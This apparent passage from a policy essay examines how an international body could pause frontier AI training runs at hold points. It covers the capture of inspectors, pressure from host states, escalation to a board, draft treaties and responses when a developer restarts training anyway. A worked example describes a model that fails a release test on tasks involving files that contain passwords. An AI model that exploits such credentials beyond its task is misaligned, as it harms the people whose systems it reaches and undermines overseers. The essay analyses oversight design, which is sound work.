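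Some evaluators can already raise substantial sums. METR reported in August 2026 that it had received commitments of about $71 million in six months. If each of the AI body's 51 staff cost $400,000 a year, including salary and overheads, the total would be about $20 million a year, as much as leaving the Saturday cluster idle for 102 hours. METR's $71 million would cover those staff for about three and a half years if it were spent on nothing else.

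Computing could cost more than the staff. If each of 65 holds a year used as much computing as the Hugging Face investigation, the bill would be $26 million. Routine holds should need much less, but the body would have to budget for the difficult ones. It should not depend on the developer for free credits as the three investigators did.

High pay may still be worthwhile. Doubling staff costs would add another $20 million a year. Developers would save about as much in idle chip time if better staff shortened each hold by a little over an hour and a half and every cluster were as large as in the Saturday case. They might then accept a fee to cover the higher salaries, but they should have no say in whom the body hires.

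## How could a developer or its government capture the inspectors?

Inspectors are captured when they drift toward serving the interests of those they inspect. This could happen without a bribe or a threat, and the inspectors may not notice it. They could be swayed by hoping for a better-paid job, working every day beside people they like, or seeing only the evidence the developer provides. The host state can also put pressure on inspectors because it decides who may enter the country. The case for letting an inspector release a run weakens as that inspector leans further toward the developer.

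Under the limited delegation suggested earlier, a captured inspector couldn't release a failing run alone, because the criteria are fixed and a second reviewer has to agree. More likely, the inspector would stop asking awkward questions. If an engineer let slip on that Saturday that the reported result was the best of five test runs, a friendly inspector might ignore it, and headquarters would never find out.

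### Money and future jobs

Some of the best evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where certain factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

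Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

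The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It also provides little evidence about residence, because the auditors only visited. Another engineer could repeat their measurements the next day, but nobody can easily recheck a question that an inspector chose not to ask.

An international body would pay its own inspectors, which removes the most direct route to capture. The evaluators now working inside AI companies have less protection. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and is funding the work directly. The two firms had already announced a commercial partnership in December 2025, including a jointly run business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one of the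 things an evaluator needs and rules out holding equity in the company under evaluation.

Commercial ties like this have gone badly wrong before. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud. The people at Accenture who assess Anthropic's safeguards have colleagues whose business depends on staying on good terms with Anthropic. There is no evidence that Accenture has softened any finding about Anthropic, and a firm of its size could survive losing one customer more easily than a small nonprofit could.

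NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models. The prospect of a job could still influence an evaluator. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) says that one member of the team behind METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, requires them to disclose whether anyone on the team works for the company at the time. The answer was no, because job talks don't count as working there.

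The prospect of a job with the developer could influence an inspector even without an offer. If an inspector earns $250,000 a year and the developer would pay $1 million, five years in the job would bring an extra $3.75 million. If a reputation for being reasonable raises the inspector's chance of being hired by 10 percentage points, that reputation has an expected value of $375,000, or a year and a half's pay.

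However, being strict can also help a regulator's career, because companies want to hire people who know what regulators look for. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. That fits poorly with the idea that regulators earn those jobs by being lenient. AI inspectors may be more exposed to capture than bank examiners, since only a handful of companies could use their most specialised skills.

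### Sharing the company's outlook

Bank supervision offers a natural test of whether some inspectors are more lenient than others. State and federal officials take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues could therefore compare the two at the same bank in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), without worrying that the tougher examiners were sent to the weaker banks.

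Federal examiners lowered a bank's safety rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, which suggests that the stricter federal ratings were at least partly justified. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because of future job prospects. They seemed to be lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources.

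A resident inspector might come to care about a developer in the same way. Someone who knows the engineers and has watched them prepare for months may find it hard to impose a delay that takes up their weekend, let alone one that loses them their lead over a competitor. Agarwal and colleagues compared examiners with different employers, but both kinds visited the banks, so the results can't show whether living near a bank would have made either kind more lenient.

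A study of restaurant inspections comes closer to testing the effect of familiarity. Using Florida records, Jin and Lee (2018, *A Tale of Repetition*) found that an inspector new to a restaurant reported roughly 13 to 18 percent more violations than one making a second visit. The gap was larger when the previous inspector had been there many times. It arose partly because some inspectors were stricter than others and partly because new inspectors noticed things that returning ones missed. An inspector can get used to a dirty kitchen without wanting to please the owner, and a resident inspector at an AI company could get used to a monitoring system that breaks every week.

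GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) examined the safeguards against capture at the OCC, a bank regulator that has stationed examiners permanently at large banks. It found that the OCC had several layers of review but weak requirements for documenting decisions. If a senior official softens a finding after talking to the bank and nobody records why, a later reviewer can't tell whether the bank persuaded the official or pressured them. The report didn't assess the examiners' decisions, establish how often this happened, or compare examiners based in banks with those based elsewhere.

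People who evaluate AI companies often know people who work there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR's staff would have to withdraw from much of the work if they followed the rules for accountants.

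METR has also acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected its study of four companies in early 2026. It let any company withdraw without publicity until the company approved the use of its non-public information. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant to the main assessment. Each choice is defensible, but an inspector who made all of them would be easier on a developer than one who made none.

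Yet METR keeps publishing conclusions that Anthropic would presumably prefer to avoid. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is evidence against simple capture. But a critical review harms a developer much less than an extended hold, so the review doesn't show how the same people would behave if their hold were keeping a cluster idle.

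### Relying on the company for information

A developer that controls what inspectors learn can lead them to the conclusion it wants, even if they are loyal to the public. The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows how this can happen.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. During development, Boeing had expanded what MCAS could do, and the Department of Transportation's Inspector General later found that key FAA certification staff hadn't known about the change.

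A congressional committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and hadn't told the agency. Boeing itself considered such a slow response potentially catastrophic. In a 2016 survey that the committee published, 39 percent of responding employees with these delegated duties said they felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.

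These employees worked for Boeing, so they were more like the company's own representative at an American nuclear hold point than a resident inspector. The case is a strong argument against letting a developer's staff approve releases in the body's name. It is weaker evidence against residents, because an official who worked in the building but for a separate employer might have heard about the simulator test. Moving the decision to headquarters wouldn't fully solve the problem either, since senior officials gave way at both Davis-Besse and the FAA.

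Evaluators inside AI companies depend on the host for both records and people to talk to. As described above, OpenAI limits which employees Apollo can speak with freely and must approve each member of Transluce's team. AI companies have sound reasons to control who sees their secrets, but the employees they approve will probably be those who worked on the safety case and believe in it. An inspector also needs to hear from employees who don't believe in it.

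Employees may also avoid inspectors for fear of losing their jobs. Around early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally, without giving details, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property.

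OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that it had dismissed the three researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what they had disclosed in their public letter, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI hasn't explained publicly what the breach was, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

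For an inspector, the effect on other employees could matter more than who was right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC, 2026). An engineer with that worry won't mention the five test runs. US nuclear rules (10 CFR 50.7) forbid companies to punish employees for giving the NRC safety information, but companies can still dismiss them for other reasons. Host states would need a similar law for AI, and someone outside the company to decide the real reason for a dismissal.

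Evaluators have tried to set minimum terms themselves. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for one-on-one conversations with staff, direct access to company boards, and protection from retaliation, including funding that an evaluator can count on after an unflattering report. It also says an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company, a condition that Accenture doesn't appear to meet. In his earlier post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's own members are closely tied to AI companies through shared funders and former employees.

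### Pressure from the host state

A government that wants its developer to stay ahead can influence the choice of inspectors. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA sends a state the name, nationality and qualifications of each inspector it proposes. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse, and can withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors.

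Iran used this right in September 2023, when it withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who had worked at its enrichment plants. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, said this removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. He accepted that the agreement formally permitted such withdrawals but called this one disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran said it was responding to pressure from the United States and European governments. The agency could send other inspectors, but they didn't know the plants as well.

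States can also make the job unpleasant. In October 2019 Iran turned an IAEA inspector away from Natanz, saying that a detector had reacted to traces of explosives, and briefly prevented her from leaving the country. The agency disputed Iran's account. Inspectors who are citizens of the host state may be even easier to influence, because they may later need a government job or a security clearance there. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to take instructions from any government, but it can't stop their home government from denying them either one.

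A state that could refuse inspectors freely would be able to choose lenient ones without speaking to them. Suppose the AI body has 20 site inspectors, of whom six are especially hard to fool, and picks teams of four at random. Without refusals, a team has a 79 percent chance of including at least one of the six. If the host state knows who the six are and can refuse all of them, the chance falls to zero. If it can refuse only two people, the chance is still 67 percent.

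An AI inspection body would have one advantage over the IAEA. A state can keep nuclear inspectors out and go on enriching uranium, but if training runs stay on hold until someone decides to release them, a state that refused too many AI inspectors would stall its own developer's runs. This advantage lasts only while the state is willing to enforce the hold.

### Inspectors who are too strict

The opposite of capture is an inspector who holds up safe runs. The inspector may fear blame for an accident, dislike the company, or want a competitor to catch up.

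An inspector who used the full 24-hour extension at all 13 of a developer's annual holds would delay training by almost two weeks and cost the developer about $62 million. But the pattern would be easy to notice. If inspectors normally extend one hold in ten, the chance that an ordinary inspector would extend six or more out of 13 is about 1 in 1,100. Leniency is harder to detect, because a release that should have been an extension looks like any other release.

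An inspector could also serve a rival state by passing on what they see. In the 1990s the United Nations commission UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons, using many experts on loan from governments. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's monitoring work to spy on the Iraqi military. Iraq had made such accusations for years, and the reports damaged UNSCOM's credibility with other governments. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, made its inspectors UN employees.

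Current AI evaluators can have ties to a host's competitors too. Goodfire, which is assessing training runs at OpenAI, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32 percent of its revenue in 2025 and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6 percent, all of them unrestricted. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, but this rule doesn't cover an interest in the developer's competitors.

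### What the remedies cost in expertise

Most protections against capture make it harder to use the people who know the most. An AI inspection body would be recruiting from a small field, so it has to consider this when choosing protections.

| Remedy | What it mainly protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Dependence on one developer's money | Little expertise, but it needs a reliable way to collect the money |
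| Cooling-off period before joining a developer | Hope of a future job | Fewer applicants, and skills that go out of date |
| Limit on years at one site | Shared outlook | Knowledge of the company |
| Random second reviews | Leniency and strictness from any cause | Specialists' time |
| Mixed-nationality teams | Pressure from one state, and service to another | A smaller choice of people for each site |

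Pooled funding is the easiest to recommend. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. A contribution of 0.05 percent of AI-related capital spending would cost each leading company roughly $10 million to $50 million. Five companies would provide at least $50 million a year, enough for the staff of 51 described earlier (about $20 million) and up to $26 million of computing.

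Anthropic also favours pooled or government money in the long term, CNBC reports. A voluntary pool could still shrink after an unpopular decision, so the body would want host states to collect the contributions as a levy. Some American lawmakers prefer to license evaluators, an approach California recently wrote into law. A government could then take away a careless evaluator's licence, but licensing alone doesn't change who pays the evaluator.

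A cooling-off period is more expensive. Wills, in his work on supervising AI developers, suggests that supervisors wait several years before working for a company they supervised. If one in five of the 51 staff left each year and the body paid each of them for a year of waiting, at up to $400,000 a person, it would spend about $4 million a year. A two-year wait would double that and keep former staff away from frontier models for a long time.

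The body could narrow the ban to developers whose runs the person had inspected. That would leave site inspectors several possible employers. Specialists at headquarters work on every developer's runs, so even the narrower ban would force them to leave the industry for a while. For them, it might be enough to require immediate disclosure of any job talks with a developer and remove them from that developer's cases.

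Hiring people from a developer raises the same problem in reverse. PNAS, a scientific journal, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, according to Bak-Coleman. An AI body that excluded everyone who had worked for a developer in that time would lose most of the people who understand current training methods. Bak-Coleman also describes a more useful model from American heart-disease guidelines, which lets an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned. An engineer who had recently left OpenAI could help the remote desk read evidence about an OpenAI run, while somebody else signed the decision.

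The NRC gave up some independence in return for experience when it raised its limit on a resident's time at one plant to ten years. Ten years would be a strange limit for AI, since Anthropic was founded only in 2021. If a new inspector needs six months to learn how a developer works, they would spend a sixth of a three-year posting learning, or a quarter of a two-year one.

Rotation also creates a risk in AI that it hardly creates in nuclear power, because an inspector who moves from one developer to another takes knowledge of the first company's training methods to a competitor. Moving inspectors between a site and headquarters would reduce that risk, and would put people on the remote desk who know what the staff on site might have left out.

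Random second reviews do the most for their cost. The body could pick one in five past decisions at random and have a separate team repeat the tests and interview the staff again. With 65 holds a year, that would mean 13 reviews. If an inspector had overlooked problems at five holds, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one of them would be reviewed. The reviewers would need to gather their own evidence, as the engineers in Gujarat did, because rereading the inspector's report would only show whether it was consistent.

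Reviews of real holds won't detect small differences between inspectors, because each inspector takes part in too few. An inspector who releases 12 runs out of 13 may be no more lenient than one who releases ten out of 13. The body could instead give all 20 site inspectors the same ten old cases, with the developers' names removed, and see who would have extended each hold. That would reveal needless strictness as well as leniency, but not the effect of friendship with a particular team.

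Mixed-nationality teams make it harder for one government to control what headquarters hears. If one of the two inspectors on duty comes from the host state, the other should, where possible, come from a state with no frontier developer. Export controls and security clearances will limit which foreigners a host admits, and few states without a frontier developer have many people who can judge a frontier model. Each inspector should be able to report to headquarters separately, so that neither can block the other's concerns.

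## What happens when the inspector and the developer disagree?

If an inspector and a developer can't agree on whether a run may continue, the case should go to more senior officials and, if necessary, to the central board. The run should stay on hold until the officials or the board decide, and each step should have a deadline so that the developer doesn't wait indefinitely. A developer that restarts training without permission is a harder problem, because only governments can force it to stop.

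### An escalation ladder

Under the limited delegation suggested earlier, the inspector and a reviewer at the remote desk can together release a run that clearly passes. Every other case goes to the senior official on duty (the duty director). The central board, made up of representatives of member states, is above the director. A full board can't easily meet at a weekend, so three of its members would serve as a duty panel. The times below are guesses.

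| Who decides | Who can send them the case | Time to decide | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspector | Nobody has to; every hold starts here | 12 hours after the developer delivers the agreed records | Test results, logs and access to staff |
| Remote desk | The inspector or the developer | Two hours, within the same 12 | Test records and the checkpoint's hash, then the inspector's opinion |
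| Duty director | The inspector, the desk or the developer; automatic if the 12 hours run out | Up to 72 hours after the 12-hour deadline | A short statement of the disagreement, both reviewers' opinions and the developer's reply |
| Duty panel of the board | The inspector, the desk, the developer or the host state; automatic if the director runs out of time | 48 hours | The director's file and reasons, without training code or other trade secrets |

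The run stays on hold at every step of the dispute, including any appeal, just as an inspector's order at an American mine stays in force during an appeal.

Releases need an extra safeguard. If the director decides to release a run but the inspector or remote reviewer objects in writing, the run should stay on hold until the panel has voted. Otherwise training would resume before anyone considered the objection. Any member state could also complain about a release, but its complaint alone shouldn't stop the run, because a rival could then delay every run by complaining.

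The people at each step are suited to different disagreements. The inspector and the desk can settle questions of fact, and the director can decide on exceptions to the criteria. The panel should take cases where the body's staff disagree about how much risk to accept, or where the host state objects. Its members will mostly be diplomats and officials, so they shouldn't try to count the failures again.

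If everyone used all the time available, the Saturday run would stay on hold until 14:00 on Thursday. The extra 120 hours would cost the developer $24 million. Most disputes should end much sooner, because the director can often answer the same afternoon.

### The Saturday case goes to the panel

By noon on Saturday, the larger test has found 15 failures in 2,000 trials. The release criterion allows 12. Suppose three of the 15 are ambiguous, like the disputed case in the first test. The developer argues that the instructions contained a mistake, so the true count is 12 and the model has passed.

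At 12:10 the inspector refers the case to the remote desk. By 13:00 the desk has confirmed the checkpoint and the count, but neither the desk nor the inspector can change the criteria, so they send the case to the duty director. The director phones both sides.

A failure caused by an unclear instruction may reveal more about the test than about the model, so the developer has a point. But the body had decided in advance that ambiguous cases count as failures. If the director dropped that rule after seeing the result, developers could dispute every failure. The director refuses the exception and orders another 2,000 trials.

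They produce 13 more failures, which makes 28 in 4,000. That would have passed if the body had planned a test of 4,000, but it hadn't. At 17:00 the director proposes to release the run for one day of training, up to a new hold point. The remote reviewer objects. Across both batches, six failures involved ambiguous files, and four of those files contained passwords. The reviewer thinks another day of reinforcement learning could make the model better at using them.

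The case goes to the duty panel because of the objection, and the panel has until Monday evening to decide. Its members meet by video on Sunday morning and hear from the developer, the director and the reviewer. At 13:00 they vote two to one to release the run for a day, provided engineers first remove the passwords from the machines the model can reach. Training resumes at 15:00 on Sunday, 25 hours after the original deadline, and the delay has cost $5 million.

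The dissenting member might have been right. The panel can decide in less than a day, with named people responsible for the decision, but it can't remove the uncertainty.

### Ninety-one days in 1993

International boards have usually taken much longer. In 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material. The plutonium it declared did not match the nuclear waste, and the agency's analysis suggested that there was undeclared plutonium. Inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to store waste, and North Korea refused.

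The Director General then requested a special inspection, the agency's formal procedure for seeking access beyond ordinary inspections. The dates come from his report on the dispute, the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993).

| Date in 1993 | What happened | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | The Director General requests information and access to the two sites | 0 |
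| 25 February | The Board of Governors calls on North Korea to agree without delay | 16 |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 31 |
| 18 March | The Board repeats its call | 37 |
| 1 April | The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance and reports it to the UN Security Council | 51 |
| 11 May | The Security Council calls on North Korea to comply and asks the Director General to keep consulting it | 91 |

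In its April report, the IAEA Board also told the Council that the agency could not verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material. The Council's resolution imposed no penalty, and North Korea called it interference and an obstacle to talks. In August, North Korea let inspectors do only part of their work, and three days of talks in Pyongyang in September made no progress.

At the Saturday run's cost, 91 days of idle chips would come to about $437 million. But slow voting was only part of the problem in 1993. The Board acted within 16 days of the first request, and even a vote that same afternoon would not have opened either site, because North Korea controlled access to both.

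Delay also helped North Korea, which could keep operating its plants while the diplomats talked. In May 1994, 15 months after the request, it hastily removed the fuel from a reactor. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* explains that this prevented inspectors from checking the core's history, which they needed to determine whether North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared.

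A hold on a training run reverses this incentive. The developer loses money while the board deliberates, so it has good reason to cooperate. Evidence could still disappear, so the body should require developers to keep every checkpoint and log connected with a dispute, and the inspector should record the hashes of these files as soon as the dispute begins.

### The 12-hour rule for chemical weapons

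Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention is meant to prevent this kind of delay. Any member state can request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council at the same time. If the request is in order, the Director-General starts preparing immediately. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives.

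The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of all its members agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the state that made the request nor the state under inspection may take part in the decision. The Council can keep discussing the case after that, but this may not delay the inspectors.

Stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. If both states in the dispute belong to the Council, 39 members can vote. Nine of them can keep the inspection going by voting against stopping it, abstaining or not attending. If the convention had instead required three-quarters of the Council to approve each inspection, the same nine could have blocked one.

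Under this default, a divided or slow Council can't block an inspection. Inspectors may still not get in, because the inspected state has to admit them, and it may protect secrets unrelated to the convention. To discourage abuse, the Council reviews each inspection afterwards. If the request was abusive, the Council considers whether the requesting state should pay some of the cost. An AI body could similarly charge a state whose baseless complaint had kept a cluster idle.

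States have been reluctant to request challenge inspections, even in serious cases. On 14 April 2018, a coalition led by the United States launched airstrikes on Syria, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions its choice of one target. Some officials and analysts had warned years earlier that challenge inspections would stop deterring violations unless states began to use them.

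Part of the difficulty may be that a state has to accuse another openly, and may fear an accusation in return. A missed deadline or an inspector's written objection should therefore be enough to move a case up the AI ladder, even if no government is willing to complain.

An AI body couldn't apply the 12-hour rule directly to releases, because wrongly resuming a run could do much more harm than an unnecessary inspection. The equivalent default is for the hold and the investigation to continue while the board deliberates.

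### Who should vote?

A board member whose country hosts the developer will probably lean toward release. A member whose own companies compete with the developer has a reason to prolong the hold. On a panel of three, one such member can greatly affect the decision.

Suppose a decision requires two votes, and each impartial member has the same 10 percent error rates as the independent reviewers in the two-signature example.

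| Members of the panel | Dangerous checkpoints released | Safe checkpoints held |
|---|---|---|
| Three impartial members | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Two impartial members and one who always votes to release | 19% | 1% |
| Two impartial members and one who always votes to hold | 1% | 19% |
| One impartial member, one who always votes to release and one who always votes to hold | 10% | 10% |

If the host state and its main rival each held a seat on the three-member panel, their votes would cancel out. The third member would then decide alone, so the panel would be no more reliable than one person.

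The board could instead exclude both from voting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but let them read the panel's file and argue their case. Suppose the board has 15 members, five of whose countries have frontier developers. A panel of three chosen at random from all 15 would have a 74 percent chance of including at least one of those five. The body could draw the panel by lot from the other ten shortly before each hold, which would leave less time for lobbying.

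The ten countries on the panel wouldn't be entirely neutral, because some would be allies of the host state or depend on trade with it. The United States and China also wouldn't easily accept that ten smaller countries could delay one of their companies. Excluding the two from the panel makes its decisions fairer, but it also makes it harder to get the treaty signed.

The panel also has to be reachable. If each member answers the phone within an hour 90 percent of the time, a fixed panel of three will be complete only 73 percent of the time. If the body names five people and any three can decide, enough of them will be reachable 99 percent of the time.

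The full board could keep the power to overturn the panel, but only by a large majority. If three-quarters of the ten eligible members had to agree, overturning a decision would take eight votes, so one powerful state would have to persuade many others. The panel's decision would stand until the board voted. Giving individual states a veto would be much more damaging, because the host state could block any hold on its own developers, and a rival could prevent a run from ever resuming.

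### Two draft treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty for MIRI. The treaty aims to prevent anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity until such AI can be built safely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP.

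The draft gives on-site inspectors a power that none of the resident teams in nuclear, missile or chemical inspections had. Before a run in the approval range can start, the inspectors representing the United States and China must both agree in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.

Once training begins, the treaty's permanent staff, called the Coalition Technical Body, hold the power to stop it. They can ask for checkpoints and, if they see worrying capabilities or behavior, order a pause until they consider it safe to continue. This is close to the division of work suggested for hold points, in which people on site check the facts and headquarters judges the difficult cases.

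The Saturday run would be illegal under this treaty. The compute limit is so low that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty by consensus, with only the United States and China as members at first. Each member could veto the technical body's decisions. As the draft is worded, the United States could therefore cancel an order to pause an American run. It could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory, because the Council must approve each one by consensus.

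Scher and colleagues argue that the rules have to reflect the power of the two countries with the most advanced AI, and they expect each country to use its own intelligence services to check on the other. They are probably right that neither country would sign without a veto. But if both had a veto, a pause order would bind each country only when it was willing to obey.

The draft's other deadlines are fairly short. A state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. It would have to admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call. In urgent cases, the Director-General could tighten the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. An AI body with hold points could likewise let an official act first and require the board to confirm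 the decision later.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes allowing frontier training under supervision. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

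Under this plan, technical experts would make the first decision, and they might agree faster than diplomats. But each institute belongs to a government, so the network would need a rule for cases where the host country's institute wanted to continue and the others wanted to pause.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* leaves more to national regulators. According to the paper, they may eventually have to approve frontier runs in advance and require independent tests throughout training, while an international agency develops common standards and carries out inspections. A national regulator could settle a dispute quickly and enforce the result, but it would also be the regulator most likely to care about the developer's success.

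How useful hold points would be depends partly on where a treaty sets its limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Their bans start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two would license or monitor runs from 10²⁵ FLOP and ban them only above 10²⁷. Hold points belong in the wide range between those two limits, where training is legal but supervised.

A treaty also has to settle who must prove what. Scholefield and colleagues report that the researchers they review disagree on this. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to provide evidence that a model is safe. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof that a model is dangerous, and recommends designing tests that would convince them, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

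On that Saturday, the developer could fairly claim that 28 failures in 4,000 trials did not prove the model dangerous, and the reviewer could reply that they didn't prove it safe either. An inspector could almost never prove danger overnight, so a body that required such proof to maintain a hold would release nearly every run. The release criterion suggested earlier puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is more practical for a short hold. It needs an appeal process, though, because the UK's AI safety institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a model as safe.

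### If the developer restarts anyway

Suppose the panel votes to extend the hold, and at 03:00 on Monday the chips start working again. The restart may be a mistake, since software on large clusters often restarts interrupted jobs automatically. The inspector should tell the remote desk and ask the engineers on duty to stop the run. If it is still running an hour later, the body should treat the restart as deliberate.

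The inspector can record when training resumed and from which checkpoint, save copies of the power and network readings, and keep asking for an explanation. They shouldn't try to cut the power, because they might injure someone or damage equipment, and the company's guards could easily remove them. The American commander at Votkinsk was in much the same position when the Soviets took their railcar back.

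The body can declare a breach, refuse to consider the developer's other runs, and inform its member states and the public. The duty director should send this notice without waiting for a vote, because training continues during any argument.

Only the host state can physically stop the developer. Its courts can order the company to stop, and police can enforce the order or have the electricity cut off. The state needs a law authorizing this before the hold, since a parliament couldn't pass one overnight. A fine alone might not be enough. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3 percent would be $600 million, about the cost of leaving the Saturday cluster idle for 125 days. A fine that size should deter a developer facing a two-day extension, but perhaps not one that believes it is a month from overtaking its competitors.

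If the host state supports the developer, the inspectors may not be able to stay. From 1994 the IAEA kept inspectors continuously at North Korea's Nyongbyon nuclear site to monitor a freeze that the country had agreed with the United States. On 12 December 2002 North Korea said it would end the freeze. It began cutting seals and disabling cameras ten days later, and on 27 December, 15 days after its announcement, it ordered the inspectors to leave. The agency's Board referred the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and the Council expressed concern in April. The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea announced a nuclear test.

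Other states could respond faster to a defiant AI developer if they had agreed beforehand on what to do. They could stop selling chips to the host state, restrict trade or freeze assets. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues goes much further. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it would let a member, as a last resort, sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards.

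They argue that stating this openly makes the threat more credible and therefore less likely to be carried out. But the same threat could start a war between nuclear-armed states. The review would also be weakest in the most dangerous case, where the United States attacked a Chinese data centre or China attacked an American one, because the Council would contain only the attacker and the victim and could decide nothing unless both agreed.

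Even milder measures require other governments to believe that the run has restarted, and they may not trust each other's intelligence. The inspector's record of the restart would help because the host state had agreed to let the inspector collect such evidence. Inspection records could also prevent an attack over a false alarm.

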